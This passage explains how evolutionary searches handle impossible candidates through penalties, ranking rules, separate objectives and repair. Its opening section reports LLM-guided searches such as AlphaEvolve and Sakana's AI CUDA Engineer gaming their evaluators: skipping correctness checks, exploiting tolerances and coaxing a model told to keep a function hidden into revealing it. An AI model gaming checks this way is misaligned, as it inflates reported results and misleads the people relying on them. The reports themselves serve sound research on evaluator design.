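In a newer family of searches, each candidate is a computer program and a language model writes the mutations. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. It gives some of the higher-scoring programs to a language model to edit, and a user-supplied evaluator runs and scores each new program. The language model can read a description of the task, so its mutations are better informed than a random change such as replacing a 20 with a 23. But selection still depends only on the score. The constraint that matters is that the program does its job, and the search enforces this only to the extent that the evaluator checks it.

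This weakness is older than language models. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. The winning candidate returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on comparing each program's output with files containing the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. The researchers found out by reading the programs, which were clearly still broken.

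A much-publicised case from February 2025 is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that combined evolutionary search with language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana AI reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on 186 of 250 tasks, and speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. Clark (2025) recounts in the newsletter *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus. The company then admitted that the search had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In its statement, which appears in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company also mentioned other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks and apologised to readers.

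The benchmark, KernelBench, has received many such programs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common patterns, including kernels that do no work yet pass because the evaluation code reads the answer from reused memory. Other programs contain a real kernel but never call it.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later measured how much the loopholes had inflated the speed-ups. They ran a new version of the search on 200 of the tasks and obtained an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Most of the apparent gain was therefore false, but a useful real gain remained. Individual kernels on the flawed tasks had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

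Searches can produce invalid results even in mathematics, where a construction either has the required property or lacks it. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loose checks. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere, a computer can test it only at a finite number of points, and a function that dips below zero between those points still passes.

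Tolerances cause similar trouble. *math discovery at scale*, a copy on neonvagabond.xyz of a blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who took part in the work, describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first version of the check accepted distances that were equal to within a tolerance ε, which allows degenerate answers. If several corners lie closer together than ε, all the distances between them are nearly zero and count as equal, much as Punch's carbon atoms all sat at one point.

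In another of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking questions about it. A cheap language model, instructed never to reveal the function, answered the questions. The programs evolved to phrase questions so that the reply sometimes began by restating the function, for example by remarking that it was straightforward to decide whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. The best programs were then the ones that extracted such replies fastest. The mathematicians stopped the leak by restricting the answers to yes and no, but the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

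*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using AlphaEvolve, suggests that language models make these failures more elaborate. One user told the researchers that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The study calls such results a frequent failure pattern. An AI critic reviewed each experiment for known loopholes before the search started and caught many of them, but new ones still commonly appeared during the runs.

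Sometimes the missing rule is a single line. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. Two evolved programs kept everything, which the evaluator allowed because it did not check that the number of items kept matched the memory budget. The researchers added that check, corrected the programs and tested them again.

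A perfect score deserves particular suspicion. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search for better software to guide AI agents through programming tasks. The resulting software scored 100 out of 100 on all three measures because of the scoring rule. The original software had a combined score of 46.7 on the same 30 tasks.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a failure rate. The researchers ran each of three search methods 40 times on each of five tasks and checked whether the best program from each run had really done the task.

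| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Serving requests | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data | False price reported | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points for large triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

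The evaluators for the last two tasks check the output themselves, which probably explains the zeros. Most runs on the other tasks were sound, but people who run such searches report the best result, so a rare fault can still distort what they report. Three of the 120 scheduling runs ended with a false schedule, and one of these gave its search method the highest score of all, 5.06 times the best that the same language model achieved by writing independent programs. When Oved and colleagues removed the false schedules, that ratio fell to 1.02. The rate of false schedules also depends on the language model. With a different model, none of the 118 best scheduling programs they checked had this fault.

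A program with an inflated score can also take over a population. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that once one inflated score dominates the choice of parents, the rest of the search becomes effectively meaningless. Its remedy is to have a separate AI agent read each program that passes the tests and bar suspicious ones from becoming parents.

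### Impossible or merely unexpected

Experts sometimes call things impossible that turn out to be real, so their disbelief doesn't prove that a result is impossible. Lehman and colleagues devote much of their collection to legitimate but unexpected results.

Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have a stock of different gaits to use if it was damaged. Their search looked for the fastest gait for every combination of the fractions of time that each foot spent on the ground. In one combination, none of the six feet ever touched the ground, and the team assumed that no gait would fit it. But the search found one in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. A constraint that at least one foot must touch the ground would have excluded this workable gait.

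Babak Hodjat's case began much like Feldt's. Hodjat was testing a computing platform on a standard problem, in which a set of rules must pass on the correct one of several input signals. The evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to do this. The team suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tested a solution on every possible input, and it was correct every time. The software always applied the rules in a certain order, and the solutions relied on that order for part of the selection.

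Feldt and Hodjat each had a result that looked too good to be true, and neither could tell from the score whether it was, so they had to check it by a method that did not share any fault in the score. Feldt looked at the force itself, which turned out to be enormous. Hodjat's problem was small enough to test completely.

A check can often be designed so that its errors count against the candidate. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided the sofa into small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. Any imprecision could only reduce the computed volume. AlphaEvolve, which had taken advantage of looser checks,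 still produced a design with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of about 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates. Across all 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36.

The most convincing check of a physical design is to build it. Professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He evolved several, and one of them, once built, stayed in use for nearly two decades. Building a design shows that it can exist, but not that it will work elsewhere. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip that told two signals apart perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

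The hiring rule also rejects some possible candidates because it assumes that nobody studies and works in the same year. A 30-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 10 of work breaks the rule by six years and scores 20, twice the best score of anyone who obeys it. This person could exist if they finished school at 26 and had held a job since the age of 20. The 20-year-old with 40 years of work is impossible even without that assumption, because they would have worked for twice as long as they had been alive. A filter that enforces the rule as written discards both, and the employer loses a real and rather strong applicant.

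## Penalties, ranking rules and separate objectives

A filter at the end of a search cannot stop selection from favouring impossible candidates for many generations beforehand. Penalties, ranking rules and separate objectives act during selection, and they differ mainly in how many impossible candidates become parents.

### A penalty on the hiring score

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the score:

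F(x) = f(x) − λ · v(x)

Here v(x) is the violation and λ is the penalty weight, the number of points subtracted for each unit of violation. In the small hiring example, v = max(0, 6 + E + W − A), the number of years by which a person is too young for their schooling and work. Suppose for now that everyone who breaks this rule is impossible, so possible people keep their scores.

At λ = 1.2, the 20-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work breaks the rule by 46 years and falls from 60 points to 4.8, below the highest score for a possible person, which is 10. But a 30-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 10 of work breaks the rule by only six years, and so falls only from 20 to 12.8 and ties for first place with four others that are also six years too young.

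| λ | Score of (20, 20, 40) | Score of (30, 20, 10) | Best possible score | Is the winner possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 10 | No |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 10 | No |
| 1.8 | −22.8 | 9.2 | 10 | Yes |
| 2.5 | −55 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

An impossible candidate has f = E − 6 + v, so its penalised score is

F = E − 6 − (λ − 1)v.

When λ is below 1, each year of violation still adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts, so the 20-year-old still ranks first. When λ is above 1, each year of violation lowers the score, so the candidates that only just break the rule do best. The 30-year-old drops below 10 when 20 − 6λ < 10, which means λ > 5/3. Any weight above 5/3 also puts every other impossible candidate below 10.

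This threshold depends on the features' step sizes, the score and the unit used to measure the violation, as well as on the rule. It is above 1 only because age and work come in ten-year steps, which leave even the best possible people with four spare years. If the features could take any value in their ranges, any weight above 1 would be enough. The original hiring score, which uses whole years and gives two points for each year of work, needs a weight above 2 for the same rule. Measuring the violation in months would divide all these weights by 12.

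Finding 5/3 was easy because the example has only 100 combinations. In a real problem, the calculation would require the score of the best possible candidate, which the search is meant to find.

### Why a very large weight is not the answer

In the survey *Theoretical and Numerical Constraint-Handling Techniques used with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Coello Coello recommends the "minimum penalty rule", which sets the penalty just above the level at which infeasible candidates no longer score best. A heavier penalty drives the search away from the edge of the feasible region, where the best candidate often lies.

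Consider a search that changes one value at a time and keeps only changes that improve the penalised score. Suppose it reaches the 60-year-old with 13 years of schooling and 40 years of work, who has a score of 6. No single change can raise that score without breaking the rule.

- At λ = 1.8, it can raise schooling to 20. The new candidate is six years too young but scores 9.2. Cutting work to 30 years then gives a possible person with 10 points, the best available.
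- At λ = 2.5, its only improvement is to raise schooling to 16, which gives an impossible candidate with 7 points. No further single change helps, so the search ends on someone who is two years too young.
- From λ = 3 upwards, there are no improvements, and the search stays at 6.

The best candidate overall is a possible one at all three weights, but this search can reach it only at the lowest weight. The impossible candidate with 7 points is an artificial local optimum, a point that beats its neighbours only because of the penalty. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, warns that large weights can create such points. A genetic algorithm is harder to trap than this one-step search because it makes random choices and keeps many candidates at once.

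The penalty weight can still be too small or too large, as Deb found when searching for the cheapest design for a welded beam, a standard engineering problem with four variables and five constraints. Deb ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each weight. With a weight of 1, 13 of the 50 runs never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10 per cent of the lowest known cost. With larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but most of the results cost over 50 per cent more than the best one. Deb's explanation is that the first feasible design had such an advantage over the rest of the population that its descendants took over before the search found anything better.

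### Rejection and changing weights

Rejecting every infeasible candidate, often called the death penalty, is equivalent to making the penalty weight infinite. It needs only a yes-or-no test, so it works even when nobody can measure how badly a candidate breaks a rule. It is reasonable when feasible candidates are common, as in the hiring example, but fails when they are as rare as in the Linux model described earlier, because the search then has almost no candidates to breed from.

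A static penalty keeps the same weight throughout the run. With several constraints, the user needs either a weight for each or a common scale. A beam's stress may exceed its limit by thousands of units while its thickness is wrong by a fraction of an inch, so Deb divided each violation by a typical size before adding them up. Coello Coello describes a more elaborate version by Homaifar, Lai and Qi that uses different weights for different levels of violation and needs 30 parameters for six constraints with two levels each.

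Some static penalties only count the broken constraints. Under such a penalty, the 20-year-old with forty years of work loses as much as the 30-year-old who is six years too young, since each breaks one rule. The search then gains nothing by moving closer to the possible region. Kuri's version, which also appears in the survey, had trouble on a problem where the starting population contained no feasible candidates. The candidates' scores were nearly all the same, and Kuri had to run another genetic algorithm first to find a better starting population. Coello Coello cites a guideline from Richardson and colleagues that penalties based on distance from feasibility perform better than those based on the number of broken constraints.

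A dynamic penalty grows during the run, so the search can explore at first but must obey the rules later. Joines and Houck multiplied the violation by (C·t)^α, where t is the generation number, and used C = 0.5 with α = 1 or 2. On the hiring score, the α = 1 version would have a weight of 1.5 in the third generation, 2 in the fourth and 2.5 in the fifth. The weight would pass through the useful range almost at once and reach 50 by generation 100, when the penalty would be close to rejection. A slower schedule may suit a problem better. Kazarlis and Petridis tried six growth curves on two industrial planning problems and got the best overall results when the penalty grew with the square of the fraction of the run completed. But Coello Coello considers a good dynamic penalty as hard to design as a good static one, and the results of Joines and Houck's method were very sensitive to its constants.

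Adaptive penalties set the weight according to how the search is going. A typical rule raises λ when the best candidate has been infeasible for several generations and lowers it when the best has been feasible for just as long. For the hiring score, this would keep the weight fluctuating around 5/3 without anyone having to calculate that number. The user still has to choose how long to wait and how much to change the weight, and *Ranking Constraints via Topological Dual-Directional Search in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (2026)* describes a well-known self-adaptive penalty from 2006 as highly sensitive to the choice of penalty factors. The rule also has little information to use when the population has no feasible candidates.

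### Ranking candidates without a weight

A weight is necessary only because the penalised score adds points to years of violation. Deb avoids the addition. Many genetic algorithms choose parents by tournament, in which the program draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Deb defines "better" by three rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher score wins.
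3. Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The program never compares a score with a violation, so it needs no weight to balance the two. It also doesn't need to score infeasible candidates, which saves time if each score requires a slow simulation.

Under these rules, the 20-year-old with forty years of work in the hiring example drops from first place to last, because that combination has the largest violation of all 100. The 30-year-old who won at λ = 1.2 now ranks below every possible person, even a 60-year-old with ten years of schooling and no work, who scores −40. The four possible people with 10 points share first place.

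Deb tested the rules on a two-variable problem in which about 0.7 per cent of the search space was feasible. All 50 runs found a feasible solution, and 58 per cent came within 1 per cent of the optimum. Deb compared the rules with an older method that also puts feasible candidates first but lets the score affect how infeasible ones are ranked. With a weight of 1, 11 of that method's 50 runs settled on high-scoring infeasible points and found nothing feasible.

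Under these rules, the first feasible candidate still beats all the others and can take over the population, as happened with heavy penalties on the beam. Deb's remedy is a form of niching in which two feasible candidates compete only if they are close together in the search space, so different kinds of solution can survive. On a problem with 38 constraints, all 50 runs with niching and mutation improved on the best solution previously reported. The results also depended on the encoding, and only two of 50 runs came within 1 per cent of the optimum when Deb stored the variables of the two-variable problem as binary digits.

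Deb's third rule also ignores how promising an infeasible candidate is. The 60-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work is one change away from the best possible score, but ranks below every possible person and below the impossible candidates that are only two years too young. *REFINE (2026)*, a paper on evolving written rules for sorting security alerts, similarly objects that feasibility-first ranking treats a set of rules that catches 87.5 per cent of genuine alerts the same as one that catches 75 per cent. A set must catch every genuine alert in the test to be feasible, and the first set may need only one more rule. Outright rejection does treat the two sets the same, but Deb's third rule would rank the first higher.

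Stochastic ranking sorts the population by comparing pairs of candidates. If both are feasible, it compares their scores. Otherwise, it compares their scores with probability p_f and their constraint violations with probability 1 − p_f. At p_f = 0 this gives Deb's rules, and at p_f = 1 it ignores the constraints.

With p_f = 0.45, when the program compares a possible person who scores 10 with the 30-year-old who is six years too young, the 30-year-old wins 45 per cent of the time. Impossible candidates with high scores can therefore become parents, but the odds slightly favour candidates that obey the rule, and the effect adds up over many comparisons. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (2025)* uses the method because it makes no assumptions about the problem and has only one parameter, which is easy to tune. However, the odds do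 not depend on the size of the violation or the score advantage, so the 20-year-old who is 46 years too young also wins 45 per cent of such comparisons. The program should record the best feasible candidate separately, because the top of a random ranking may be infeasible.

The ε-constraint method treats every candidate whose violation is at most a tolerance, ε, as feasible, applies rules like Deb's, and reduces ε to zero during the run. In the hiring example, everyone qualifies with a tolerance of 46 years, and the best score is 60. The best score falls to 20 at six years and 12 at two years. Below two years, only people who could exist qualify, and the best score is 10. The population can therefore approach the possible region gradually, which is particularly useful for equality constraints because they are hard to satisfy exactly.

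The difficulty is deciding how fast to reduce ε. *RDEx-CSOP (2026)* sets ε from the violations in the current population. The tolerance admits about 80 per cent of the candidates at the start and about 20 per cent halfway through the budget, and it is zero for the last fifth of the run. If ε shrinks too quickly, the method becomes equivalent to Deb's rules. If it never reaches zero, the winner is likely to break the rule by as much as the tolerance allows, because the score still rewards violation.

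### Violation as a separate objective

A search can also treat a high score and a low violation as two separate goals. One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on either goal and better on at least one. The program favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, which together form the Pareto front.

This method needs no weight either, but the front can fill up with impossible candidates. In the hiring example, 34 of the 100 combinations are undominated, and 30 of those are impossible. The 20-year-old with forty years of work is among them, since nobody else scores 60. A search that spreads its effort evenly along the front would spend most of it on impossible candidates, so practical versions favour feasible ones. Venkatraman and Yen use a first phase that ignores the score and only reduces violations until it finds a feasible candidate. Coello Coello and Mezura Montes's *Constraint-handling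 in genetic algorithms through the use of dominance-based tournament selection* uses dominance to decide individual tournaments, without a penalty or niching.

Simonetto and colleagues tested separate objectives on the loan data described earlier, with its ten relationships between features. They first turned each rule into a number:

| Rule | Violation |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is tiny |
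| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several allowed values | The distance from a to the nearest of them |
| P and Q | The violation of P plus the violation of Q |
| P or Q | The smaller of the two violations |

The total violation is the sum of the violations of each rule. For example, a loan whose instalment is 200 but should be 332 has a violation of 132. The user only has to write down the rules.

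The way a rule is written can change the size of the violation. The rule that a person without a job works zero hours can be written as "employment is 1, or hours are 0". Someone with no job and a 40-hour week then has a violation of 1, the smaller of 1 and 40. If the rule is written as hours ≤ 168e, where e is employment, the violation is 40. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, as Simonetto and colleagues assume, makes the violation about 0.24 in both versions.

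The search started from a rejected loan application and looked for an altered copy that a neural network would accept. The copy also had to obey the rules and stay within a set distance of the original. Simonetto and colleagues gave their genetic algorithm three objectives: the network's decision, the distance and the total violation. They filled the starting population with copies of the original application, which already obeyed the rules. These are the results for 4,000 applications:

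| Method | Obeyed the rules | Changed the decision | Met all the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, unaware of the rules | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| The same, corrected afterwards by a solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient search with a penalty | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Genetic algorithm with three objectives | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% |

The search that did not account for the rules never produced a copy that obeyed them. Correcting its output with a mathematical solver also failed. Either the solver found no application that obeyed the rules and was close enough to the original, or the one it found no longer changed the decision. This second failure was possible because the correction enforced the rules without also requiring a changed decision.

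The gap between the first and last rows overstates what separate objectives contribute, because the first method was not a genetic algorithm. The third row is a fairer test of adding constraints, since it uses the same kind of gradient search as the first, and success rose only from 0 to 9.85 per cent. The rest of the improvement may come from the separate objectives, from searching with a whole population or from both. Success also depended on the model that made the loan decisions. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the genetic algorithm still satisfied the constraints in 99.98 per cent of cases but met all the aims in only 41.51 per cent.

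### Infeasible candidates as stepping stones

Several of these methods deliberately keep impossible candidates because these can lead to better feasible ones. The impossible 60-year-old with 20 years of schooling and 40 of work, for example, led from a score of 6 to the best possible score of 10. More generally, if the best candidate lies at the edge of the feasible region, some candidates just outside that region have most of the same values.

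Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, keep infeasible candidates in a separate population. Their method, usually written FI-2POP, breeds feasible candidates for high scores and infeasible ones for small constraint violations. Parents mate only within their own population, but the program tests every child and assigns it to the feasible or infeasible population accordingly. Infeasible parents can therefore contribute a feasible child to the main search, and the program keeps the infeasible children of feasible parents for possible further breeding instead of discarding them.

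The method needs a measure of violation but no weight. It can also start without any feasible candidates, and in one earlier application it took more than 2,500 generations to find the first one. A search that rejected infeasible candidates would have had nothing to select from until then.

Kimbrough and colleagues examined the exchange between the two populations on a problem with three continuous and four yes-or-no variables. In one run, which they call representative of their experience, each population had 50 candidates, and the infeasible parents produced about three feasible children per generation throughout. Over 5,000 generations, the average violation in the infeasible population fell from 0.28 to 0.013. The objective values of the infeasible candidates also moved towards the optimum, although the program never selected them on that basis. The search came within about 0.5 per cent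 of the best known value by generation 136 and practically reached it by the end.

FI-2POP helps less when the best candidate lies well inside the feasible region. The second population then mostly slows the search, and Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that it could even pull the search toward a slightly worse solution near the edge. They suggest that plain rejection might do better here.

Breeding only for low violation can also favour parents whose feasible children score lower. In the hiring example, the highest-ranked candidates in the infeasible population would be those who are two years too young, such as a 60-year-old with 16 years of schooling and 40 of work. A single change can turn one of these into a possible person with at most 6 points. Candidates who are six years too young and have 20 years of schooling rank lower, but a single change can turn any of them into a possible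 person with 10 points. *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation (2022)* addresses this by training a surrogate model to predict how well an infeasible parent's children will score, and weighting the prediction by the chance that they will be feasible.

Evidence on whether stepping stones help in practice comes from symbolic regression, where each candidate is a formula scored on how well it fits some data. The constraints concern the formula's shape. For example, engineers may know that a plate's friction falls as pressure rises, so a formula that predicts the opposite is wrong however well it fits.

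Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, added such constraints to two kinds of evolutionary search. One gave infeasible formulas the worst possible fitness, which amounts to rejection, and the other used FI-2POP. They tested both on 42 datasets, including noisy and noise-free versions of the same problems. No unconstrained search produced acceptable formulas in every run, but both constrained searches did so most of the time.

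Acceptable formulas usually had larger prediction errors. Two versions of the search with rejection did worse with constraints than without on 27 and 32 of the 42 datasets. The search that used FI-2POP did worse on 19, but its underlying algorithm was different, so this does not prove that keeping infeasible formulas was better. With constraints, its error also rose sharply on some datasets. On one of the friction datasets, the median went from 4.35 to 35.90 per cent of the data's variance. Checking the constraints roughly doubled the running time of the FI-2POP search and made the search with rejection about five times slower.

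The check itself may cause part of this drawback. To test a formula over a whole range of inputs, Kronberger and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. These limits can be much too wide. For *x* between 1 and 3, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always zero. A formula can therefore obey a constraint and still fail the check. A method that rejects infeasible candidates discards such a formula, while one that keeps them can still use it as a parent.

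*Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) made a more direct comparison between rejection and two searches that treated each constraint's violation as a separate objective. The tests used 13 physics formulas and four levels of noise. When a standard search ignored the constraints, between 63 and 94 per cent of the formulas it produced broke at least one of them. With rejection none did, and with separate objectives at most 1.6 per cent did.

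Keeping infeasible formulas seems to have improved accuracy. In the tests without noise, NSGA-II, the better-known of the two searches, had a lower median error than rejection on ten of the 13 problems and tied on the other three. On the hardest problem its error was 7.4 per cent of the variance, against 71.8 per cent for rejection. However, the difference was not significant in the statistical test that Haider and colleagues applied to the overall rankings. The advantage also disappeared on inputs outside the range of the training data, where, without noise, NSGA-II had a lower median error than rejection on six of 16 problems and a higher one on six.

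### Combining the methods

Recent work tends to combine these methods instead of choosing one. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization (2025)* observes that most newer algorithms build the older techniques into larger frameworks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Component Auto-Configuration of Differential Evolution Algorithm for Constrained Optimization (2025)* trains a model to choose among seven options during the search, including rejection, a weighted penalty, feasibility rules, a fixed tolerance and stochastic ranking. This range of options suggests that none is known to be always best. Deb reports that Michalewicz and Schoenauer found something similar in the 1990s. They tested several methods and found that each worked well on some kinds of problem and badly on others, so they recommended the static penalty.

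One search method could be better on average than others when the constraints stay fixed and only the score varies, as when an employer keeps the same rule about age, schooling and work but often changes the scoring formula. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods that learn about a problem only by trying candidates perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Kimbrough and colleagues prove that this result does not carry over to problems with fixed constraints, provided that candidates differ in how far they break them. The proof does not identify the better method, and Kimbrough and colleagues say it is unknown whether their own would beat random search.

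## Repairing impossible candidates

A repair operator changes an impossible candidate's features until they satisfy the constraints, whereas a penalty only lowers the candidate's score. For example, the program can repair a 30-year-old with 13 years of schooling and 40 years of work by raising the age to 60 or cutting the work to 10 years.

The program first checks which constraints the candidate breaks. It then chooses which features to change and gives them new values. Finally, it either stores the repaired version in the population or uses it only to calculate the candidate's score.

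Choosing which features to change is the hard part, because a broken constraint doesn't show which value is wrong. The impossible loan from earlier was 10,000 at 1 per cent a month over 36 months, with an instalment of 200. Raising the instalment to 332 repairs it, but so does cutting the loan to about 6,020 or extending it to about 70 months. The choice is easy here because a bank calculates the instalment from the other three values, but age, schooling and work aren't calculated from one another in this way.

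### Repairs for the hiring example

The 30-year-old candidate came from crossing (60, 13, 40) with (30, 20, 0). For both this candidate and the 20-year-old candidate with the highest score of all, the table shows the best result of each way to repair it.

| Candidate | Features the repair changes | Best result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 13, 40) | Age | (60, 13, 40) | 6 |
| (30, 13, 40) | Work | (30, 13, 10) | 6 |
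| (30, 13, 40) | Schooling | None | – |
| (20, 20, 40) | Any one feature | None | – |
| (20, 20, 40) | Age and work | (30, 20, 0) and three others | 10 |
| (20, 20, 40) | Age and schooling | (60, 13, 40) | 6 |
| (20, 20, 40) | Schooling and work | (20, 13, 0) | 6 |

Raising the child's age turns it back into its first parent, which undoes the crossover. Reducing its work instead produces a new person with the same score.

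Repair often turns an impossible child into a copy of a parent. Suppose again that the population contains each of the 50 possible people once, so that 16 per cent of the children are impossible. If the repair raises age by as little as possible, 60 per cent of those children become exact copies of a parent. The rest have the same schooling and work as a parent but are younger, so they score higher than that parent. Cutting work by as little as possible produces a copy in only 15 per cent of cases, but it fails in another 10 per cent, because a 20-year-old with 16 or 20 years of schooling is impossible even with no work.

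The 20-year-old needs two changes. Repairs that keep the schooling can reach the best possible score, 10, while those that keep the age or the work can reach only 6.

Repair can also help a search make linked changes. Getting from (50, 20, 20) to (60, 20, 30) takes two mutations. Adding the ten years of age first lowers the score, and adding the ten years of work first breaks the rule. If mutation adds the ten years of work and the repair then raises the age, the program makes both changes in one step. A repair that cuts years of work would undo the mutation instead.

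### Greedy and gradient-based repair

There is no standard way to design a repair operator, and Coello Coello (2002) thinks the success of repair depends mainly on the user's ability to devise a good one. Many repair operators are greedy, meaning they make whichever change looks best at each step without considering later steps.

The usual example is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and a candidate packs a tent (6 kg, worth 30 points), a stove (5 kg, 20 points) and a blanket (4 kg, 12 points), which together weigh 15 kg. A greedy repair keeps removing the item with the fewest points per kilogram until the rest fit. It takes out the blanket and then the stove, leaving only the tent, worth 30 points. A second pass that puts back any removed item that still fits would return the blanket, bringing the total to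 exactly 10 kg and 42 points.

If the features can take any value in their ranges, the program can calculate a repair from the gradient of the violation, which gives the rate at which the violation grows as each feature increases. Chootinan and Chen (2006), in *Constraint handling in genetic algorithms using a gradient-based repair method*, built such a repair into a simple genetic algorithm and tested it on 11 benchmark problems. For a single constraint with violation v and gradient ∇v, the smallest change that removes the violation is

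Δx = −v · ∇v / |∇v|²

This is exact when the constraint is linear. For a curved one, the program has to repeat the step.

In the hiring rule, each extra year of schooling or work adds one to the violation and each year of age subtracts one, so the gradient is (−1, 1, 1). The 30-year-old is 29 years too young. The formula divides those years equally, adding 9.7 to age and taking 9.7 each from schooling and work. This gives a person aged 39.7 with 30.3 years of work and 3.3 of schooling, below the permitted minimum of ten. Putting schooling back to ten breaks the rule again, by 6.7 years. Splitting those years between raising age and reducing work gives a 43-year-old with ten years of schooling and 27 of work, who scores 4. Raising only the age, to 59, would have given a score of 7.

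The smallest change therefore does not give the best score, and which change is smallest depends on the units. If the program stored age in months and the other features in years, the first step would raise the age by only about a month and take almost all of the 29 years from schooling and work.

### Changing as few features as possible

Statistical agencies repair impossible records on a large scale, because people and businesses make mistakes on surveys. *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata* (Kim, Cox and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1997 estimate that national agencies spent 40 per cent of their business survey budgets on finding and replacing faulty values. It gives the example of a person with more years of work experience than years of life, like the 20-year-old in the hiring example.

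Most automatic systems follow a principle that Fellegi and Holt published in 1976, which is to change the fewest answers that will make the record satisfy every rule. Finding those answers is harder than it looks. Greenberg (1986), in *The Use of Implied Edits and Set Covering in Automated Data Editing*, explains the difficulty with two rules for a household survey:

- Nobody under 15 has ever married.
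- The spouse of the head of the household is currently married.

Suppose one rule forbids anyone under 15 from being married or widowed, and another requires the spouse of the head of household to be married. A record that describes a widowed 12-year-old as the spouse of the head breaks both rules. Changing only the marital status can't repair it, because "married" breaks the first rule and every other status breaks the second. Together, the two rules imply that nobody under 15 can be the spouse of the head, so the repair has to change the person's age or relationship to the head.

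Fellegi and Holt's method therefore derives the implied rules first. It then lists every rule, stated or implied, that the record breaks, and looks for the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each rule. They proved that those features can then always be given values that satisfy every rule. The widowed 12-year-old breaks three rules, and no single feature appears in all three, so the repair must change two.

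The same method explains the repairs in the hiring example. Combining the hiring rule with the permitted ranges gives three implied rules.

| Rule | (30, 13, 40) | (20, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Age is at least 6 + schooling + work | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Schooling + work is at most 54, since age is at most 60 | Obeys it | Breaks it |
| Age is at least 16 + work, since schooling is at least 10 | Breaks it | Breaks it |
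| Age is at least 6 + schooling, since work is at least 0 | Obeys it | Breaks it |

The 30-year-old breaks two rules, and both involve age and work, so changing either feature is enough. The 20-year-old breaks four rules. No single feature appears in all four, but any two features together cover them. The method treats the three possible pairs as equally good, although one leads to a score of 10 and the other two lead to 6.

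Changing the fewest answers makes sense when correcting a survey record because the record describes a real person or business, and most of the answers are probably right. An impossible candidate in a genetic algorithm has no true version to recover. Small repairs do preserve more of what the candidate inherited from its parents, but this is a weaker argument for them.

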